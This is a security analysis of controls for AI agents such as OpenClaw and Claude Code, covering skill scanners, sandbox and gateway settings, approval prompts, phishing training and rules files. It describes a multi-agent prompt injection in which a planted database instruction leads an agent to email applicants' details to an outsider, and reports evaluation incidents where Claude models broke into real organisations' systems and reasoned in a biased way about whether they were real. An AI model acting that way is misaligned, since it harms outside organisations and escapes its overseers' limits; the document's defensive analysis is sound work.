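Scanners for agent skills have similar problems. ClawHub uses three scanners: VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus products; a static analyser, which examines files without running them; and a scanner based on a language model. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had two experienced reviewers examine 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settle their disagreements. The scanners missed between 39% and 78% of what the reviewers flagged, after weighting to represent a pool of 276 skills. The three scanners disagreed on 38% of the 61,990 skills they had all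 assessed.

A flag in this study meant that a skill deserved human review, a much broader category than malware. The miss rates therefore do not directly contradict OpenClaw's "High when enabled" rating for virus scanning, but they do mean that the rating should not extend to every kind of harmful skill.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) examined 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills had been flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the marketplace judged malicious in its final verdict, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector, which looks for risky behaviour in agents, flagged 75.3% of the skills that the marketplace judged merely suspicious. These comparisons rely on the marketplace's verdicts, which may also be wrong.

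### Four causes of failure

An automated control can fail because it does not cover the attacker's path, its code has a bug, its rule is wrong, or something it permits is vulnerable.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an attack can succeed in a system of several agents even when each agent's own protection works as designed, because nothing protects the step between them. They protected three agents with CaMeL, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. The third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

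Giving each agent CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. The researchers then built a version that carries untrusted data between agents in a separate channel, which the planning model cannot read. They tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models, and none succeeded. They estimate that the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4% for any one model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this benchmark is too easy to show how much CaMeL protects the newest models.

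Bugs can undermine a sound design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports several holes in CaMeL's defences. In one, which Peters-Gill and colleagues explain, the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. Suppose a program changes a variable from "no" to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the variable keeps its original value and its trusted label, even though that value now reveals something about the email. The multi-agent version of CaMeL inherits this flaw. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended small, simple mechanisms because ordinary use rarely exercises forbidden paths, so errors there can go unnoticed for a long time.

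A control with perfect code can still enforce the wrong rule. For example, a path check may correctly limit an agent to a project folder that contains the company's passwords. The agent can then read the passwords, and every test based on the written rule will pass. Similarly, Palumbo and colleagues warn that a language model may omit or invent a condition when it translates a policy from ordinary language into formal rules. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

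Finally, a control may work as its designers intended but permit the use of a component that has a flaw. Suppose a sandboxed agent can use a document converter that runs outside the sandbox. If an attacker takes over the converter through the agent, the attacker can reach everything the converter can, even though the sandbox has worked correctly. The consequences can extend to other organisations. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

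Anderson's second condition suggests that any program that can act without being checked is part of the security mechanism and that a plan should list it as such. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, under which every program has only the access its job requires, limits the damage if such a program fails.

### Consistency and correctness

These error rates are an argument against preferring automated controls. The weakest of ClawHub's scanners missed nearly four-fifths of what two careful reviewers flagged. Anyone who could have those reviewers examine every skill would do better to rely on them than on that scanner.

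The objection is right about that comparison, but the study used the reviewers' judgement as the standard, so it cannot show how accurate they were. The reviewers had five and seven years of experience in software security, written criteria and time to discuss difficult cases. Few people who install a skill have any of these. There is also little visible feedback on ClawHub, where Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

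Automation makes a control consistent, meaning that it operates every time, but does not ensure that it gives the right answer. A filter with a bad rule will repeat the same error whenever that rule applies.

The share of harmful skills a control catches depends on both how many skills it examines and how many of the harmful ones it recognises. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of harmful skills but has time to examine only one skill in five, chosen at random. She will catch 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the harmful skills. A scanner that examines every skill and recognises 22% of the harmful ones does slightly better, although it is much worse at judging any single skill. The reviewer would have to examine about a quarter of the skills to match that scanner, and about two-thirds to match the best scanner in the study, which caught 61%.

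Calling a control automated therefore means that it behaves consistently. Showing that it behaves correctly takes separate evidence, which is easier to get for some automated controls than for others. If a path check gives a wrong answer, a developer can reproduce the error and correct it for every installation that takes the update. Auditors rely on this stability when they test a control once and then watch for changes. A classifier is less stable because its error rate varies with the kind of input. Operators therefore need to test it on the tool outputs that their own agent reads, and again when they connect the agent to a new data source.

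## Why do configured controls fail so often?

The path check that ClawHub applies to one skill applies to every skill. Configured controls are less uniform, because the same software can protect one operator and leave another exposed, depending on their settings. A configured control protects a system only if four conditions hold when the attack comes:

1. Someone has enabled it.
2. Someone has set it correctly.
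3. It has stayed that way.
4. It works when set.

Published tests usually cover only the last condition, because researchers enable and adjust a control before they measure it. FORGE's low attack rates, for example, depend on someone having written suitable rules.

### How each condition fails

Some controls are off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the sandbox is one of them, so if an operator installs the software and changes nothing, the agent's commands run directly on the host machine. A missing key can also leave a control off. OpenClaw notes that ClawHub's language-model scanner and virus scanning both depend on keys and settings that the marketplace's operators must supply.

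An operator can also ask for a control and not get it. The installation guide for openskynet, a fork of OpenClaw, describes a script that turns sandbox mode off if it cannot finish setting up the sandbox. This avoids leaving a broken configuration behind, but the agent then runs without the protection its operator requested. OpenClaw handles a missing default sandbox image more safely, because commands that need the image fail with an instruction to build it, so the operator finds out at once.

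Controls that are on may still be set wrongly, often because an option does not mean what a reasonable reader would guess. The July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security* gives several examples. Operators can list commands that a paired device must refuse, but the list matches only the exact names of OpenClaw's own commands, so adding "rm", the Unix command for deleting files, blocks nothing. An empty list of permitted senders leaves a channel's slash commands effectively open to anyone, although it looks like a ban on everyone. Lists of permitted people can also identify them by names or email addresses that may change, so OpenClaw's audit recommends stable account numbers instead.

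Settings that were once right can become wrong without anyone editing them. OpenClaw's option for where the agent's commands run now defaults to "auto", which means the host machine whenever sandbox mode is off. The audit looks for operators who still assume that leaving the option unset means commands run in the sandbox. The flaw described earlier, in which OpenClaw restored a configuration file with overly broad permissions, also weakened a system's protection without the operator choosing to.

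Exceptions cause a slower kind of drift. Someone turns off a protection to find a fault, the fault goes away, and nobody turns the protection back on. OpenClaw has several flags that bypass its safeguards for outside content, and its developers advise using them only temporarily, for debugging. Operators can also suppress audit findings they have decided to accept. OpenClaw's *Security CLI* shows how to record a reason for the suppression but describes no expiry date. Still, the audit always reports that suppressions are in use, and accepting one dangerous flag does not hide the others.

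Finally, a control can be on, correct and unchanged and still not cover the attack. Many Linux users close ports with a firewall tool called UFW. If the gateway runs in Docker and Docker publishes its port, the traffic goes through Docker's own forwarding rules, and an ordinary firewall rule may not stop it, even though the firewall's settings look correct. OpenClaw's developers tell operators to add rules to a separate set that applies to Docker's traffic, and then to scan the machine's public address to see which ports are open.

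### Three settings in OpenClaw

The current edition of OpenClaw's *Security* describes the software's defaults as conservative. That is fair for the gateway's network binding and for messaging, but the sandbox has no protective default.

| Setting | Protective default | What removes the protection | What the audit can do | What it leaves to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway binding | Accepts connections only from its own machine | Choosing a wider binding, or using a container image, which starts with an exposed one | Report exposure, missing authentication and weak tokens | Changing the binding or authentication |
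| Who may message the agent | Unknown senders receive a pairing code; only listed groups have access | Setting direct messages or groups to "open" | Report open access; restrict many open groups automatically | Closing open direct messages |
| Sandbox | None; it starts off | Leaving it off, or later allowing commands to run outside it | Report some contradictory settings | Turning it on and choosing what it covers |

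People have good reasons to widen the gateway's binding, such as wanting to use its control page from another computer. OpenClaw's developers recommend a Tailscale feature for this, because it leaves the binding local and handles remote access separately. An operator who widens the binding anyway is still protected by authentication, which is on by default. Set-up creates a shared access token even for a gateway that only local programs can reach. But anyone who guesses a weak token or obtains a leaked one has full control of the gateway.

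To open direct messages to everyone, the operator must set the policy to "open" and add an asterisk, which matches any sender, to the list of permitted senders. A single mistyped word is therefore unlikely to open them. Defaults vary between messaging services. A few workplace services, including ClickClack, trust every member of the workspace by default.

The sandbox is the easiest of the three to get wrong. OpenClaw's minimal example turns it on in "non-main" mode, which covers group chats but leaves the agent's main session on the host. Direct messages share that main session unless the configuration isolates them, so an operator who wrote the configuration by hand could approve a new sender and let that sender's requests run outside the sandbox. The "all" mode covers every session, but the gateway, its plugins and any "elevated" commands the operator has allowed still run outside the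 sandbox.

Operators can also make a mistake with the sandbox less dangerous by explicitly requiring commands to run in it. If sandbox mode is off, the commands then fail, which reveals the problem. If the operator leaves the setting on "auto" instead, the commands run on the host with no failure to show that the sandbox is off.

The audit command can find many of these errors if an operator runs it. OpenClaw's *Running the security audit* advises doing so after any configuration change and before exposing the gateway to a network. A plain audit reads settings and files, and an optional deeper audit also tries to contact the running gateway. The automatic repair does not replace passwords, disable tools or change network exposure, presumably because an operator may have chosen those settings deliberately and a sudden change could cut off legitimate access.

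Even a clean audit can miss problems. One check looks for an outdated version of Node, the program that runs OpenClaw's code, but it examines the copy running the audit, and the gateway may be using another. The repairs also vary between versions. The July documentation lists restoring log redaction as a repair, but the September documentation does not, so an operator who relies on the repair command should check what it does in the installed version.

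### Counting exposed installations

OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, when it was also known as Clawdbot and Moltbot, and security companies began counting the installations they could reach over the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched internet-wide scan data for web pages with the titles OpenClaw gives its control page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported what the security-rating company Bitsight observed over 13 days.

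SecurityScorecard, another rating company, published larger counts, which were reported by Infosecurity Magazine in *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and by Constantinescu (2026) in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. The latest figure is the least certain and comes from longform.social, an independent site that quotes Censys.

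| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight, reported by Cruz | More than 30,000 |
| By 9 February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | 40,214, on 28,663 internet addresses |
| By 12 February | SecurityScorecard, reported by Constantinescu | More than 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys, reported by longform.social | 63,070 |

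The two companies used different methods, so the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 does not show that half of the operators corrected their settings. A count of installations also differs from a count of addresses, since one address can host several installations.

These are all counts of reachable installations, meaning those that respond to a stranger's computer. An installation is exploitable only if the stranger can then make it do something harmful. The Censys search shows only reachability, because a page with the right title may still require a token before it does anything.

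SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 OpenClaw installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run commands on the machine (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is 32% of the 40,214 installations, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable. The two figures probably count different things, and neither is a safe estimate of how many installations an attacker could take over, because exploiting a known flaw may still require a login or a mistake by the user. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but this does not show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

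The counts also don't give a failure rate, because that would require the total number of installations, and an internet scan can't detect the ones that accept only local connections. The protective default may have worked on most machines or on few.

Both Censys and OpenClaw describe the local binding as the default for an ordinary installation, so most of the exposed gateways must belong to people who widened the binding, put another server in front of it or used a container image. Constantinescu reports that SecurityScorecard blames "convenience-first defaults". That explanation fits the sandbox and the approval prompts, which are both off by default, but it doesn't fit the binding well. An operator who changes only the binding can therefore expose an agent that runs commands on the host without approval.

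### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Large organisations with security staff make the same kind of mistake. On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains how it happened.

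The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. Anthropic's prompt told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open without either company knowing. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

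When the models reached real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. The consequences differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's infrastructure.
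- An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same company. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

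The ratio of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, reflects how often an open connection led to a break-in, not how often the isolation failed. The isolation had failed in every run with an open connection, whether or not the model used it.

Of the four conditions, only correct configuration failed in the Anthropic incidents. The models reached the internet through an open path, not through an ingenious attack on the isolation. In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review, by Anthropic's account, the models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, so the control failed even when set correctly. Better settings would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, but OpenAI's environment needed stronger software or a further barrier.

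The misconfiguration lasted because it did not interrupt anything, just as leaving an address off a blocklist does not. The earliest known incident was in January, but Anthropic did not begin its review until 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic had also deliberately removed another protection: to measure what its models can do, it tests them without the classifiers that block malicious use in its public products. That made the isolation more important, because leaving one control off can be safe while another works but dangerous when that one fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on the configuration of the environment. Anthropic's later tests suggest that the classifiers on one of its public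 models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

Anthropic now places more of the blame on the models than it did at first. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real. When it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but the models' behaviour affected how much harm followed from the open connection. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic,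 which has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

Anthropic now wants its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out under close supervision before the real runs. It has also built a classifier that blocks a model's action and ends the task if the model unexpectedly gains internet access. A review of its internal evaluations found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Because Anthropic runs tests in many environments, checking a setting once would not have been enough.

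### What happens when protection becomes the default

If many people never change a setting, a vendor can protect them by changing the default. Two-step login is a good test of this because large services offered it as an option for years. It asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a tap on a phone.

Google made two-step login available to all its users in 2011. In January 2018, Google engineer Grzegorz Milka told a security conference that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. Google began enrolling people automatically in 2021. In February 2022, it announced that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that the number of compromised accounts among them had fallen by 50%.

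The default clearly raised adoption, but the 50% figure is harder to interpret. Google started with accounts that already had suitable recovery details, so the people enrolled were not a random sample. It had also made the second step easier over the years by letting people approve a login on their phone, and it was improving its other checks on suspicious logins. The announcement gave no absolute rates or comparison group. Some of the fall could have other causes, but two-step login probably contributed, because it directly blocks attackers who have only a stolen password.

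GitHub, a service on which developers store and share code, reported in May 2022 that about 16.5% of its active users had two-step login. It then began requiring two-step login, in stages, for people who contribute code, and nearly 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled. The two percentages describe different groups, and the contributors were probably more committed to the service than the average user. GitHub also introduced passkeys in 2023, which make secure login easier. Even so, people who ignored the requirement lost access to parts of the site, which is a much stronger incentive than a recommendation.

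Cloud storage shows the limits of changing a default. Amazon's S3 service stores files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, but customers could make them public through several kinds of access rule, and sometimes did so by accident. In 2018 Amazon added a setting called Block Public Access, which overrides those rules. From April 2023 it turned the setting on for every new bucket. The web console already did this, so the change mainly affected buckets created by scripts and other tools.

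*State of Cloud Security* (2024), a survey by the monitoring company Datadog of its customers, found that the block covered 79% of S3 buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. Yet the share of buckets that were effectively public stayed at about 1.5%. The earlier survey took place after Amazon's change, so the comparison leaves out the first months after the change, and Datadog attributes the increase partly to growing awareness of the problem.

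One would expect a default that applies only to new buckets to increase coverage without reducing exposure. It protects customers who would have made a mistake later, but it does not close buckets opened years ago. Some companies also make buckets public deliberately, to publish images or whole websites. Amazon could not block all public buckets without breaking those sites, so each owner has to find its old public buckets and decide which should stay open.

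## How much protection does advice to people give?

Amazon can recommend that owners review their old storage buckets, but an open bucket stays open until its owner acts. Hardening guides, warnings, staff training, usage policies and suggestions such as installing only trusted extensions also protect systems only when people act on them.

### From seeing advice to following it

Advice protects a system only if a person gets through five steps:

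1. They see the advice.
2. They understand it.
3. They remember it when the situation arises.
4. They are able to follow it.
5. They judge it worth the effort.

A person who fails at any step won't follow the advice, so the losses compound. If 80% of the people who reach each of the five steps complete it, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, will follow the advice. Rewriting the advice so that everyone who sees it understands it raises the figure only to 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

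Different kinds of advice tend to fail at different steps. An operator must find and understand a hardening guide, but has to apply each setting only once, after which the setting itself provides the protection. People have to remember training for months. They don't have to remember an on-screen warning, but may stop reading it if they see it every day. Staff may be unable to follow a usage policy because it bans the only practical way to do a task.

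Advice to install only trusted skills often fails because most ClawHub listings have no ratings or comments to help a user decide what to trust. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a partial remedy in which some developers offer directories of vetted tools but still let users add their own. The people who run the directory then make most of the decisions about what to trust.

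The effort of following advice matters even when the advice is good. An employee who spends ten seconds checking each of 100 emails a day loses about 17 minutes. That loss is certain, while the attack that checking might prevent is rare and may harm the employer more than the employee.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The best field evidence on security training concerns phishing, in which an attacker's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. The trial covered 19,789 employees and eight monthly campaigns of simulated phishing in 2023.

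The organisation randomly divided its employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated phishing email was taken to a training page. Some of these pages were interactive, and some discussed the particular email the person had fallen for. In the control group, the link led to an error page that did not mention phishing.

Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the control group and 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues found that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The choice of email affected the click rate far more, as these four examples show.

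| Subject of the email | Control group that clicked | Trained groups that clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |

Lowering the click rate from 14% to 12% barely hinders an attacker who needs only one click. If each employee decides independently, an attacker who emails 20 of them has a 95% chance of at least one click at the higher rate and a 92% chance at the lower.

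The 1.7 points measure the whole programme, including everyone who never saw a training page. Only people who clicked saw one. About 10% of recipients clicked in a typical campaign, and 56% of all employees clicked at least once over the eight months. Most of those who clicked did not read much. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and users completed only 24% of them.

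People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were given one but did not finish it. They may have learned something from the session, or more careful people may be more likely to finish training. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because completing a static page brought no similar benefit. But finishing an interactive session required answering every question, and fewer people did that than completed a static page, so those who finished may have been unusually careful.

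All employees also had to take an annual security course, much of it about phishing and similar tricks. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference to whether they clicked. There was no untrained group for comparison, so the result does not rule out a lasting benefit from earlier years, but it suggests that a recent certificate is poor evidence that someone will resist phishing.

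The trial took place in one organisation and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. It did not measure whether trained employees reported suspicious emails sooner, which could be a benefit in itself.

### Why other studies find larger effects

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies and found a much larger average effect, d = 0.75. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

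That average combines different outcomes. The effect was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour. For behaviour itself it was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, which is compatible with a large benefit or none. Prümmer told Cybersecurity Dive that the field has become very good at changing the precursors of behaviour but not the behaviour that security requires.

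The time people spend on training also differs between studies. Volunteers in one laboratory experiment that Ho and colleagues cite spent 15 minutes on it, while most sessions in San Diego lasted less than a minute. The laboratory result shows what training can do when people engage with it, but an employer needs to know how many employees will engage.

A third reason is the lack of a comparison group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that a company's training programme reduced susceptibility to phishing by 52% within six to eight months. A fall over time is hard to attribute to training unless an untrained group received the same emails. In San Diego, 30.8% of recipients clicked on the vacation email and 1.8% on the password email. An employer that sent the first in January and the second in August could therefore report a 94% fall in clicks without training anyone.

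Other controlled trials in workplaces have mostly found little benefit. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month trial with 14,000 employees, published in 2022, in which people who received training failed more often than people who did not. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, reports a small improvement, but trained employees did no better than employees who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing again. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from the reminder. The researchers also warn that training may make employees overconfident.

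*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes one exception, a field experiment with 355 students and staff at a university in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility compared with both rule-based training and no training. The test came only ten days after the training, so it shows little about how long the benefit lasts.

### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

An approval prompt doesn't rely on memory, because it appears when the person has to decide. But the protection depends on the person's answer, so the prompt has to give enough information to judge the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial agents show only a raw command on a single line.

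Even a short command can hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative.

Agent users differ in how carefully they say they review permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of those 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which researchers call approval fatigue. But 77% said they check more carefully when a request is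 to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so a user who approves routine requests without reading them may still stop at a risky one.

Knowing about the danger does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some actions without close review. These are self-reports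 from people who chose to take part, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

### What an approval rate does and does not show

The usage data seem at first to support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

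A high approval rate alone does not show that a reviewer is careless, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. One reviewer rejects all 10, along with 20 harmless requests that she considers unnecessary. Another rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, although only the first stopped any harmful requests.

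In general,

approval rate = (1 − h)s + hm

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmless requests that the person approves, and m is the share of harmful requests that the person approves. Security depends mainly on m. But if h is 1%, changing m from zero to 100% raises the approval rate by only one percentage point.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so people don't approve everything by reflex. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the figure doesn't show that they are more alert to danger when they read one.

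The 97% approval rate also excludes requests that users never see. In June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing at least some shell commands to run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Users who turn prompts off because they find them tiresome no longer affect the approval rate.

To measure carelessness, researchers have to show people requests with known right answers, then count how many harmful requests people approve and how many harmless ones they refuse. Two experiments in 2026 did at least part of this.

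Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Using the testers and the classifier together would have stopped only six more than the classifier alone.

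This is direct evidence of inattention, but Anthropic published it to support making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not damage their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The announcement also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, so the comparison covers only one of the two kinds of error.

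People did much better in the other experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven, such as buying airport lounge access or reading bank transactions, went beyond them. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

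Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Real work with a coding agent is more like that, so an operator should not count on catching 60% of harmful actions. The seven overreaching actions also varied in how harmful they were. Of the participants who saw every prompt, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were away.

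*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) rates human approval "High" for security but notes that it is vulnerable to approval fatigue. The two experiments suggest that this rating is reasonable only where prompts are few and easy to understand.

### Fewer prompts

Asking for approval less often can reduce approval fatigue. An agent in a sandbox can do many things without asking, because the sandbox limits the damage. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. But the benefit depends on the sandbox's settings, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

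After an operator introduces a sandbox, the remaining requests for approval mostly concern actions outside it, so a larger share of them is likely to be risky. A careful reviewer's approval rate should fall. If it stays at 97%, the operator has good reason to test the reviewers with planted requests.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreach they were shown, compared with 40% among participants who approved every action individually. The comparison is imperfect, because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared and Yan recruited some of this group later. But the result does not suggest that people automatically use the time they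 save to think harder about the remaining requests.

### Where advice is the right tool

Some decisions, such as whether an agent should phone the airport for a traveller, depend on what the person wants, and no one can write a complete rule for that in advance. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67% of practitioners said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. It is hard to build this judgement into a list of permitted commands, because the same command may suit one task and not another. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that prompts that people click through can create an illusion of oversight.

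People can also respond to attacks that nobody foresaw. Advice to report anything suspicious is useful here because one report can alert the security team, just as one careless employee can let an attacker in. If each of 50 employees who receive a new kind of phishing email has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Somebody has to read the reports quickly, though, or the warning will come too late to help the other employees.

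Advice is also useful before a technical control exists. For example, until OpenClaw has skill signing, telling users to check who published a skill is better than telling them nothing. A plan should name the control that is meant to replace the advice, so that the advice does not become permanent.

### Advice and checked procedures

Organisations can make human action more dependable without automating it, as workplaces do with administrative controls. It becomes more dependable when someone would notice that a person had not acted.

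OpenClaw's developers advise operators to run the security audit regularly. If a plan only repeats that advice, an operator may forget the audit for a year without anyone knowing. A company could instead make a named administrator run it every Monday and after each configuration change, save the results and record what she did about each finding. If her manager checked the records every month, he would notice a missed audit within about a month. He could also occasionally run the audit himself and compare his results with hers.

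This procedure is still an advisory control because it depends on people. But its owner knows that the job is hers, the record is evidence that she did it, and a reviewer can correct a lapse. A plan should mark it separately from advice that nobody checks. Many users of coding agents would currently have little to review, since only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit their agents' actions.

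Records have to measure how well people make decisions. UC San Diego Health made its annual course compulsory and recorded who had completed it. On average, 84% of employees were up to date, but the records didn't show who would resist a phishing email. Similarly, a log of approvals shows only that someone answered each prompt. To find out whether the answers were good, an operator has to include some requests that the reviewer should refuse.

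## What kind of control is a written instruction to the model?

Operators write advice for AI models as well as for people. They usually put it in the system prompt or in a rules file, such as CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads, or AGENTS.md, which several coding agents can read. A typical rules file lists build commands, coding conventions and a few prohibitions.

### How an instruction reaches the model

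An instruction is part of the context, the text that the model processes to produce each output. In Claude Code, it gets there and may later disappear as follows:

1. The software sends the system prompt, then the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message. If there are several such files, it joins them together.
2. During the session, it adds the user's requests and the results of each tool call.
3. The model produces its next words or tool call from all of this text.
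4. When the context is nearly full, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction.

At step 3, nothing checks the action against the rule. Training makes the model likely to follow instructions, but other text in the context can outweigh them. Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration".

Whether an instruction survives step 4 depends on where the operator put it. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), the software never compacts the system prompt, and it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md after each compaction. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder drops out of the context until the agent next touches that subfolder. A rule a user typed into the chat survives only if the summary includes it.

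Permission rules and hooks are configured controls that act outside the model, and compaction does not affect them. A permission rule is a setting that determines which tool calls the agent's software allows, refuses or holds for approval. A hook is a script that the software runs at a fixed point, for example before every tool call, and it can inspect the call and block it. Some Claude Code hooks use a model's judgment instead of an exact rule. These hooks still run every time, but the model can misjudge.

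Administrators can also install a CLAUDE.md that individual users cannot exclude. This guarantees that the model receives the text, but the model may still not follow it.

### One rule written three ways

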